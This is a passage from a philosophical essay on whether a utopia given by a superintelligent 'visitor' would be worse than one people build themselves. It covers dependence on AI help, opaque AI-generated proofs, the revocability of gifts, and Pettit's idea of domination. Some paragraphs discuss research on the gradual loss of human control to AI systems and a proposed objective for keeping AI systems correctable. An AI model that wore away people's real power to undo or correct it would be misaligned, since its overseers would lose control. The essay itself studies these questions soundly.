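Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that this makes the man's preferences very odd. The man minds receiving $250 from an AI that calculated the sum to bring him up to a target, but he would not mind receiving it from an AI that had only $250 to give. A commenter on the essay suggested more simply that the man cares what the AI would have done if he had worked more or less hard. That preference is quite ordinary. A salesman may prefer a salary plus commission to a guarantee that tops him up to a fixed sum, because under the guarantee his sales make no difference to his pay until he earns more than that sum.

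Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He observes that people pray to gods but not to gravity, because gravity does not adapt to anyone's needs. Instead, they learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and disappears once nobody needs it. He presents this only as his guess, and says he would be wrong to program it into an AI directly. He claims only that any better way of helping would have to be at least as good as this one.

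Yudkowsky's commenters objected that the improvements people want, such as that children should not drown, are complicated to state as laws of nature. A set of rules that achieved them all might need something like a mind to apply it, and people would then be living with a god again. Yudkowsky concedes that human law already fails by his standard, because nobody can know all the regulations. His own example also raises a problem, since he agrees that if the AI gave the man a flat million because it wanted him to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would be steering him. A superintelligence that chose the rules of a world because it had foreseen how every life would go under them would be doing the same thing on a larger scale.

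If Yudkowsky is right, whether a gift consists of knowledge or of results matters less than one might expect. A million dollars is a finished result, and it leaves the man in charge of what he earns. Suppose instead that the visitor gives researchers only hints about the parasite, but adds another whenever they fall behind, so that they always find the drug by 1 March. They do all the laboratory work and understand all of it, but the drug arrives on the same day whether they work hard or take the winter off.

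### What people can do when the help stops

Whether the form of a gift changes how much people depend on it is partly an empirical question. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment on this question in school mathematics. It took place in a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four ninety-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum.

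The researchers divided the students into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same kind of model but gave hints rather than answers. During practice, the GPT Base group did 48 per cent better than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did 127 per cent better. But when the researchers took the programs away, the GPT Base group got grades 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

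Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The experiment is good evidence that the form of help affects what people can do without it, because the two programs used the same underlying technology. But as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains, GPT Tutor also included input from teachers, so hints were not the only difference. The hints also prevented harm without producing any clear gain, since students who did more than twice as well in practice apparently had no advantage in the exam.

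The lower grades matter only if the students will sometimes have to do without the program. If GPT Base were always available and reliable, the loss would be much like the decline in long division skills since calculators became common. An exam without the program measures students' dependence on it, and this confound makes the result weak evidence about whether it is good for students to have solved the problems themselves.

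Later work on adults points the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards, but some kept up by asking it for explanations and doing more of the thinking themselves. The same assistant could therefore provide knowledge or finished results, depending on how someone used it, and a person who gives others a very capable tool cannot be sure which it will provide. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also from 2026, reports a loss of persistence as well, which is close to what Lessing meant by laziness.

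Knowledge from a machine can also make people more capable. Schut and colleagues (2025), also in PNAS, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them how AlphaZero would play, and then tested them on new positions. All four improved, and they could use what they learned in tournaments, where they have to play without the program. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The grandmasters were also already experts, so beginners may not benefit in the same way.

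In principle, developers can choose which kind of help their systems give. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they thought would support people's agency. In the test on learning, a simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, and a model loses seven points out of ten if it gives a complete solution. When a student asked why a statistic kept falling as she added variables to a regression, one model asked her what the statistic measured, suggested an experiment and scored ten. Another ignored her request, explained the answer and scored zero. The score therefore partly measures whether a model does what its user asks, and it doesn't show that she would have learned less from the explanation.

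### Authorship or independence

These findings suggest that knowledge is often a better gift than a finished result because it leaves people less dependent. To see whether it is also better because it gives them more authorship, we need cases in which people have authorship without independence, or the reverse.

Suppose the visitor gives humanity a one-page recipe for the liver drug and then leaves for good. Any competent pharmacist can make the drug from ordinary chemicals from then on, so people don't depend on the visitor, although none of them discovered anything. Now suppose the visitor instead leaves the instrument, which is sealed and beyond human repair. Researchers choose the compounds and find the drug through years of clever work. They have far more claim to the discovery, but if the instrument breaks, they may be helpless against the next disease.

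For a single disease, most people would probably choose the recipe, even if the drug arrived on the same day either way. That counts against the view that knowledge and tools are better gifts mainly because they leave authorship intact. The comparison still isn't perfect, since the recipe may leave people ignorant of how the drug works, and understanding may have a value of its own. A better comparison would have the visitor give either the recipe with a full explanation or the explanation alone. Neither gift leaves anyone dependent or ignorant, and including the recipe takes away only the chance to find the drug.

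A researcher who would have found a result loses something when it is given instead, and Nozick explains what, but it is much less clear that humanity loses anything. Yudkowsky, who cares a great deal about steering his own life, says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or the AI did it. This seems right for cancer and the liver parasite, and probably for most things that people want only for their effects.

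It seems less right when the gifts cover everything, because then people's own choices might make no difference to how their world turns out. Giving people knowledge instead of results would not prevent that. The visitor who times its hints so that researchers always finish by 1 March gives only knowledge, but leaves them less influence over the outcome than a visitor who unloads the pills on a beach and never returns.

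## Living with solutions nobody understands

The one-page recipe lets people make the liver drug without the visitor, but they don't understand how it works. Understanding is more than knowing that something works or that a statement is true. The recipe is therefore an opaque gift, meaning one that works although no recipient understands how.

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), held that a person understands a subject when she grasps how its parts explain and support one another. He imagined someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. If she had picked the one accurate history by luck from a shelf of bad ones, many philosophers would deny that she knows these things, but Kvanvig thought she would still understand them. Alison Hills, in *Understanding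 Why* (2016), described understanding as a kind of know-how. Someone who is told that a bridge fell because the river wore away its foundations knows why it fell. On Hills's account, she understands why only if she can also explain it in her own words and work out similar cases, such as whether a bridge on solid rock would have stood.

Understanding has obvious uses. A chemist who understands the liver drug can work out why a batch failed and fix it. She can check claims about the drug, for instance by predicting, before anyone takes it, that it is likely to harm people with weak kidneys. She can improve it, perhaps by finding a version that keeps without refrigeration, and she can give patients a better reason to trust it than its safety record so far. If understanding also has final value, it would still be worth having even if the drug never failed, needed no improvement and deserved complete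 trust.

### Three degrees of opacity

Almost everyone already uses devices they don't understand. Few passengers can explain how a lift finds the right floor, but they don't feel their lives are poorer for it, because engineers understand lifts and will come when one breaks. Perhaps no single person understands a whole airliner, but specialists in engines, wings and software can explain it between them. The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that human knowledge is a patchwork with enormous gaps, because nobody has time to understand everything. So if opacity makes a utopia worse, it must be because the community as a whole lacks understanding, rather than because individual users do.

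One person's understanding may not be enough for a community, however. Cohn discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Mochizuki would then have achieved something magnificent, but his work has had far less influence than it might have had, because other mathematicians have not been able to follow his papers fully and he has not been able to help them. If Mochizuki's understanding doesn't yet count as the community's, the visitor's understanding of the liver drug doesn't count as humanity's.

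Some solutions could be understood, but nobody understands them yet. The drug company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved headaches until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out that it stops the body making substances called prostaglandins. Few people would say it was bad to have aspirin in 1950, and its unexplained effect gave scientists a good question to study. Vane's answer later helped chemists find new painkillers.

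The most extreme gift would be one that no human could ever understand. Suppose that the only correct explanation of the liver drug requires a person to keep track of a million interacting quantities at once. A committee could not divide up the work, because the quantities make no sense separately, so nobody would ever explain this drug as John Vane explained aspirin. People would struggle to tell such a gift from one that is merely difficult, since the first sign of both is that clever people have tried to explain it and failed.

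### Proofs that nobody can read

When people object to a device that nobody understands, it is usually impossible to tell whether they dislike the opacity itself or the faults it might hide. A mathematical proof that nobody understands is a better test, because it lacks some of the defects of such a device.

| Use of understanding | A water purifier nobody understands | A checked proof nobody understands |
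|---|---|---|
| Repair | Nobody can mend it | A true theorem doesn't wear out |
| Checking | People can test the water but can't predict a rare failure | Software can check every step |
| Improvement | Nobody can adapt it to sea water | Nobody gets ideas for other proofs from it |
| Trust | Depends on its record and its giver | Depends on the software and on the wording of the theorem |

The four colour theorem, an early case, says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer then checked. No person could check them all by hand, and the proof caused a long dispute. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought the dispute arose because people still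 wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

Insight without complete proofs also causes trouble. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his own work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces as a warning. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recall their complaint that a great insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was hard to check for a different reason. It combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations, and according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees spent years on it without being able to certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer do the checking.

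AI systems began producing results of this kind in large numbers in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Mathematicians thought the 166-page manuscript was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

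On 6 October, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Within a day the company had withdrawn three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026). A sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and affected two that relied on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and a company representative said it had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The difficulty of understanding these results may well be hiding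 errors in them.

The Riemann Hypothesis is a much better test. Proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument, but no readable paper. His attempt at a written version had passed 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

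Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any such code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. Several groups ran these checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors either. The main remaining risk is that several separate programs share the same mistake.

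Software alone cannot settle whether the formal statement is correct. Somebody has to understand the Riemann Hypothesis well enough to see that the code expresses it, even if nobody understands the proof. Here the Lean community already had a formal version in its shared library, and the proved theorem matched it. A utopia given to humanity would be much harder to check, because nobody has a formal statement of what a just court or a good school is.

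Software may have checked a different proof from the one people can read, even when both prove the same statement. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So a mathematician who worked through all 166 pages of the written proof might understand an argument that nobody had verified.

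### What mathematicians miss

Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but he was still dissatisfied. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had been proving theorems for decades on the assumption that it held, so the bare answer added little to what they already believed. Fear of a hidden error doesn't easily explain Maynard's disappointment, just as it didn't easily explain the disappointment over the four colour theorem.

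De Toffoli and Duede explain what is missing by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of steps that a machine can check without understanding them. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, connect with what they know and use again. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas. They conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but not a solution.

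Much of the argument for human understanding is about usefulness. Campante, an economist, asks in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. Cohn says that understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful, but that there is a deeper reason to value it, which is that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He argues that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered. Someone who thinks that solutions nobody understands are a problem only for practical reasons could agree with nearly all of this.

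The Riemann proof also seems to be something that nobody understands yet but that people may come to understand. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. A shorter proof may be just as baffling, but the speed of the shortening suggests that much of the original length came from bad exposition, and that the original's 17 million lines are no reason to conclude that the ideas are beyond human beings.

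Whether people work to understand a result depends partly on how it reaches them. Thurston recalled that after he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians left the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because he was finishing it off. He didn't think it was exhausted. He thought part of the trouble was that he had written up his results in a way that outsiders found hard to follow. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his ways of thinking, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own. The number theorist Frank Calegari hopes for the same with the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, he tells students that understanding is the goal, and he thinks those who want it have much to look forward to.

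A giver can also keep people from understanding by withholding the proof. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. The company did not publish the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with it. Outsiders might have understood all of it if they had been able to read it. Their complaint is about trust, and publishing the proof would resolve that complaint.

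### A science that interprets

Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table*, a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal for twenty-five years. Metahumans, who are far more intelligent than ordinary people, now do all the original science and share it in forms that human language cannot capture. Human scientists have turned to interpreting this work by studying translations of metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart and trying to work out from a distance what metahuman laboratories are doing.

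The editorial accepts that metahuman science has brought great benefits. It defends interpretation partly because it adds to human knowledge, as original research once did. It also argues that human scientists may notice applications that would never occur to metahumans, such as a treatment that let ordinary adults raise their intelligence gradually. This practical argument would fail if metahumans cared enough about ordinary people to think of such applications for them. The first defence would still hold, because understanding something is worthwhile even if someone else understood it first, as it is for students who learn Newton's physics.

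The scientists in the story have lost both discovery and understanding, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the metahumans wrote superb textbooks in plain English. Human scientists could then understand most of physics but would still discover none of it. Anyone who still mourned would be mourning the loss of discovery, which Nozick's result machine isolates. Now suppose human scientists made the discoveries themselves, but only by trying millions of compounds at random, and never found out why the successful ones worked. So failing to understand a solution is not the same as not having made it.

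### Whether an opaque gift is worse for its own sake

Someone who thinks that opacity is bad in itself can argue as follows.

1. Understanding why important things work, or why they are true, has final value.
2. If a gift is opaque, no recipient understands why it works.
3. A world that lacks something of final value is worse in that respect than an otherwise identical world that has it.
4. So a world with an opaque gift is worse in that respect than the same world with a gift people understand, even if both gifts work equally well.

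The second premise only repeats the definition of an opaque gift. The third is acceptable if one remembers which worlds it compares. People without a liver drug don't understand the drug either, so an opaque drug takes no understanding away from them and saves 20,000 lives a year. It is worse than the same drug with an explanation, but much better than no drug. An opaque gift can reduce understanding if it stops people asking questions, as Thurston's theorems did for a time, because they may miss understanding they would otherwise have reached.

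Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Critics reply that opacity matters only because it conceals faults and makes recipients dependent on the giver. They can point out that passengers don't mind not knowing how lifts work, and that patients took aspirin for seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked. Recipients who can judge a gift by its results and reverse it have some protection even if they never understand it. But the premise is about "important things", and understanding a lift is not very interesting. The critics' reply may be weaker for questions such as why the prime numbers are spread as they are, or why there is a universe.

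The critics' claim that concealed faults explain the whole objection is hard to test, because nobody can reassure doubtful readers by explaining how an opaque gift avoids failure. The Riemann proof partly avoids this problem. Independent checkers give mathematicians an excellent reason to believe the proof but no idea why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians still want to know why. This is good evidence against the critics' claim.

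It is weaker evidence against the claim about dependence, because mathematicians also hoped to use the ideas elsewhere. To remove that hope, suppose that a machine will always prove any theorem on request, suggest the right questions when people can't think of them, and never break down or be taken away. Nobody would then need the ideas behind the Riemann proof for anything. Many people would probably still want to know why the hypothesis is true. But they have spent their lives in a world where understanding is useful, and their wish to understand may persist after it stops being useful, as a man who grew up poor may go on saving string after he becomes rich. The case makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

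Even if understanding matters, that doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer a built utopia to a given one. People can make things without understanding them, as they did when they baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They can also understand things they didn't make. Cohn says that no teacher can lead a passive student to deep understanding, which would make understanding partly the student's own work. But suppose a mathematician asks the visitor to rearrange her brain overnight, and she wakes able to explain the Riemann proof, answer questions about it and apply its ideas to new problems. On Hills's account she understands it, although she did none of the work.

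For Yudkowsky, steering one's own life includes some understanding of how actions lead to results. A driver has that understanding if she knows what the pedals do, even if she doesn't know how the engine burns petrol. So a people could use medicines whose workings it doesn't understand without losing any self-authorship, but it would lose some if it couldn't predict the effects of its own laws.

A giver could therefore answer the objection to opacity by explaining the gift, unless the gift is beyond human understanding. In that case the argument above has nothing to compare the gift with, because a world in which people understand it is impossible. The giver could only offer a different gift that people can understand, and it might work less well. Suppose an intelligible liver drug would prevent 95 per cent of the deaths and an unintelligible one would prevent them all. Choosing the intelligible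 drug would mean 1,000 more deaths a year, which is far too many to accept for the sake of an explanation. If both drugs saved everyone, a person who expected never to need the explanation could still reasonably prefer the drug that came with it.

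## Whether being able to undo the gift removes the objection

People who take a drug that nobody understands can at least stop taking it. Someone uneasy about humanity being given a utopia might likewise accept one as an experiment that humanity could end if it went badly. A gift is revocable by the recipients if they can undo it, and by the giver if the giver can take it back. A library book is revocable by both, since the library can recall it and the borrower can return it early, but neither the patient nor the doctor can undo a vaccination.

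If the giver can undo a gift, the gift is more fragile, because people can lose it without having done anything wrong. They may also start behaving in ways they hope will please the giver. Still, they might sometimes be glad the giver has this power, as when a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes that the owners would never have noticed. Letting the recipients undo the gift gives them some control over it, which answers the complaint that they are stuck with it, but only if they could really use that power.

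### A right to undo and the ability to do it

Suppose the visitor gives humanity machines that grow all its food, and a treaty lets people switch them off whenever they like. People then have a formal right to undo the gift. They have a practical ability to undo it if they could live tolerably well without the machines. They have an informed ability if they also know enough to judge whether they should, including what the machines do to the soil and what farming for themselves would be like.

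In the first year, farmers still have their seed and tractors, so switching off would be only a nuisance. Sixty years later, the treaty is unchanged, but hardly anyone alive has ploughed a field. The old farms fed eight billion people and there are now twenty billion, so switching off would starve most of them.

Tastes can change too, so that nobody wants to use an ability that everybody has. Suppose the Swedes in Walzer's example left the Algerians a large stock of antidote to the chemical, with clear instructions. The chemical would already have changed the people who would have wanted the antidote. As new social democrats, they would have the right, the means and the information to take it, but they would not use it, because it would give them back beliefs they now find appalling.

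In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that constitutions and laws should expire after a fixed term. He expected the reply that a generation able to repeal a law is as free as one whose laws expire by themselves. "But the power of repeal is not an equivalent," he wrote, because people can have the right to repeal a law without being able to use it. They cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils, and bribery corrupts them.

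Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar gap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They treat human agency as a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and they argue that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. They don't think delegation alone causes this, since people delegate all the time and keep ways of changing their minds.

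Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, is more pessimistic. In Sahoo's simulation, procedures for contesting decisions only postpone the point at which people can no longer recover their influence, from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, not on observations of any institution, so they are not reliable forecasts. Sahoo's more useful suggestion is that people should deliberate over some important decisions themselves, even when that is slower, because the ability to deliberate wastes away if nobody uses it. In the case of the food machines, one province might go on farming by hand. It couldn't feed twenty billion people, but it would preserve seed and skills, and anyone could go there to see what life was like without the machines.

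### What the power to undo is worth

Suppose a gift has a 0.9 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −200, where 0 is life without it. If people can't undo it, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70. If they can undo a bad gift and end up at −20 instead, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20) = 88. Being able to undo it is therefore worth 18. In general, it is worth p(L − c), where p is the chance that the gift is bad, L is the harm it would do if kept, and c is the loss people are left with after undoing it.

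The figure of 18 is based on the assumptions that people always notice a bad gift in time and never mistake a good gift for a bad one. The table shows the result of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Accepting for good | With the power to undo | Worth of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| People notice only half of bad gifts | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Undoing costs 150 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
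| People wrongly undo one good gift in five | 70 | 66.4 | −3.6 |
| The chance of a bad gift is 0.01 | 97 | 98.8 | 1.8 |

Losing skills makes the gift harder to undo, and once the burden of undoing it reaches 200, the power to undo it is worth nothing, whatever the treaty says. If ignorance would lead people to undo more than one good gift in six, they are better off without the power. This is a reason to care about informed ability as well as practical ability.

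Economists have a general version of this argument. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has a positive "quasi-option value". But if people never learned anything more about the gift, they would have no better reason to undo it later than they had to refuse it at the start, so the power to undo it would be worth nothing.

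The power to undo the gift would also be worth nothing as insurance if the gift were certain to be good. Someone might still want that power, and might even accept a slightly less good gift to have it. She may doubt the certainty, or she may think that the gift is good by today's standards but that her great-grandchildren might have different ones. Either way, she still wants insurance. Suppose instead she accepts that the gift is certain to be good and that every later generation will be glad of it by its own standards. If she still wants the power, she values control for its own sake, and experiments in which people pay to keep control suggest that she might not be unusual. But this would not show that she cares who made the world, because a person can want control over something without caring who made it.

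Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that counts the ability to undo the gift even if nobody would use it. They want AI systems to aim at preserving this power, which they measure by the range of goals people could attain. In the simplest case, a person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Someone who has to keep the gift then has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and someone who can either keep it or undo it has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, however unlikely she is to undo it. Heitzig and Potham expect a system with this aim to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but they have not yet tested this theory. One practical reason they ignore what people actually want is that human goals change and are hard to identify. The proposal is therefore not evidence that unused options matter when we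 know what people want.

### Whether keeping a gift makes it one's own

A defender of the given utopia could go further and claim that if people can reverse the gift and don't, perhaps they make it their own by keeping it. Political philosophers have said something similar about laws. Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that when a people is free to oppose its rulers' commands and stays silent, its silence counts as consent. In the chapter *The Death of the Body Politic*, he added that yesterday's law does not bind people today, but that they constantly confirm the laws they could abolish and don't. Thomas Paine agreed that a law stays in force because the living have not repealed it, writing that "the non-repealing passes for consent".

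Hume would deny that a people had consented to the gift if they could easily reverse it but never thought of doing so. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that tacit consent is possible only where a man "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and he observed that most people no more ask where their government's authority came from than they ask about the principle of gravity.

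People who do know that they have a choice are in a better position. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a driver coasting downhill, satisfied with his speed and direction, is still guiding the car as long as he is ready and able to intervene. A people that watched over its gift in the same way would be guiding its future, even though somebody else made the gift and chose the starting point.

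A people might vote on the gift in every generation, keep a good alternative in working order, and choose the gift each time by four fifths of the vote. They would plainly have endorsed it, but they would be like an editor who could cut any chapter of a novel and cuts none. She is responsible for publishing the book, but she didn't write it. In a letter of 1816, Jefferson asked for more than a vote for or against. He wanted each generation to have a solemn opportunity, every nineteen or twenty years, to choose its form of government, so that the constitution could pass down "with periodical repairs". If people amended the visitor's courts and schools for two hundred years, the result would be largely their own work. A people that could only keep the gift or return it could not make it their own by revising it.

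Finally, imagine that the twenty billion people who eat from the machines would be ruined if they reversed the gift. Hume compared a poor labourer who "chooses" to stay in his country with a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would drown if he left it. The man may like the ship, and the twenty billion may be delighted with the machines, but we can't tell that from the fact that he stays aboard and they keep the machines.

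The harder a gift is to undo, the less a people's keeping it shows that the gift is good. If a people would lose 20 points by undoing a gift and keeps it, it has shown only that it thinks the gift is worth more than −20, so it would keep a gift it valued at −15. If it would lose 500 points, it would keep a gift it valued at −400. Rousseau thought old laws deserved respect because the people would have revoked them a thousand times if they had not found them good. That is a fair inference where revoking a law is easy, but Jefferson's remarks about factions and bribery suggest that revoking one is seldom easy.

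### Arrangements that people make permanent themselves

A people can bind its descendants without any visitor's help. In a letter of 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and concluded that it does not. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not pass it on burdened with their debts. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took up the entire rent of France. He thought nobody would expect the living French to leave and give their country to the Genoese.

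Jefferson used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to work out how long an obligation could last. Half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He thought every debt, law and constitution lost its validity after that, because most of the adults who had made the decision would be dead. Hume had already considered what would follow if one generation died all at once and another replaced it, like silkworms and butterflies. He granted that the new generation might then choose its own government. But since people are born and die every hour, he thought the young had to conform to the established constitution to keep government stable.

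Jefferson's reasoning is a problem for the built utopia. He wrote that, by the law of nature, one generation is to another "as one independant nation ...". If he was right, a constitution from one's great-grandparents is as foreign as one from a visitor, and only the builders ever live in a utopia of their own making. The idea that people make a gift their own by keeping it leads to a similar conclusion. The builders' children and the recipients' children both keep what they inherited, so after one generation the two peoples would be authors to the same degree.

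In his reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison objected that a government that lapsed every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, breed factions, and risk a period with no government. A given utopia with Jefferson's time limit would have the same weakness, since its hospitals would close if parliament could not agree on renewal in time. Madison preferred to infer that people assented if they did not dissent, although he conceded that a chance to reject a law protects people from oppression better than a power to repeal it.

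He also thought that the living have a right to the earth only in its natural state. The improvements the dead have made come with an obligation, which the living should meet as long as it does not exceed the benefit they have received. Under this rule, the giver of the utopia could attach very heavy conditions forever, because the benefit is enormous. Few people would accept that, which suggests that the size of a benefit can't justify making its terms permanent.

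Permanence is sometimes harmless. If the visitor wiped out the liver parasite, nobody could ever bring it back, and hardly anyone would want to. People worry more about a permanent voting system because they can easily imagine later generations wanting a different one. In *Rights of Man*, Paine attacked the English Parliament of 1688 for trying to bind posterity to the end of time, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. The English had written those clauses themselves, so permanence can be a fault even in arrangements that people make for themselves, and it is a separate fault from being given.

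A reader can test whether permanence is her only objection by imagining two countries with the same clause, which nobody may ever amend. In one country the citizens' great-grandparents wrote it, and in the other a visitor did. If she objects to both clauses equally, she objects to permanence. If she minds the visitor's clause more, she can then suppose that both countries can amend their clause easily and know how to do it well. Any preference that remains is about who wrote the clause, and being able to undo the gift will not remove it.

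## Benevolent rulers and freedom from domination

Suppose people can undo the visitor's gift whenever they like, but the visitor moves into a house on the hill above the capital. It has never overruled a judge or closed a newspaper, but it could do either at any time, and nobody could stop it. If freedom is the absence of interference, the people are entirely free. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for almost thirty years that people in this position are not free, because they can act only with a more powerful party's permission. Philosophers call his view republicanism, after ancient Rome, where people contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who depended on his master's will even when the master left him alone.

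### Pettit's account of domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, an agent interferes in a choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. A roadblock removes the option of driving into town, and a false report that the bridge is down misrepresents it. An agent can dominate without ever using its capacity to interfere, but it must know that it has that capacity. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, associating with others and making contracts. A neighbour who could repaint your gate at night has some power over you, but he doesn't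 threaten your standing as a free person.

The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if the agent could choose or reject it at will, without being forced to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves saw them. He means only that nothing checks the power. Some readers took the word to mean "unjust", which would make the definition of freedom depend on a theory of justice. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", meaning that the person interfered with doesn't control the interference.

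In Simpson's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for the key and she refuses to return it that night, she interferes on his terms and doesn't dominate him. If she kept the key because she had decided on her own that he drank too much, she would dominate him, even if the cabinet stayed shut for just as long.

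The standard case is the kindly master, who could interfere with his slave at will but lets the slave do whatever he wants. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, and compares him to a horse whose rider lets it choose the way but keeps hold of the reins. The master's good character and sincere belief that interfering would be wrong make no difference, since he could change his mind. Pettit accepts only external checks, such as a law enforced by courts, or internal ones that make the master unable to interfere, as a phobia would.

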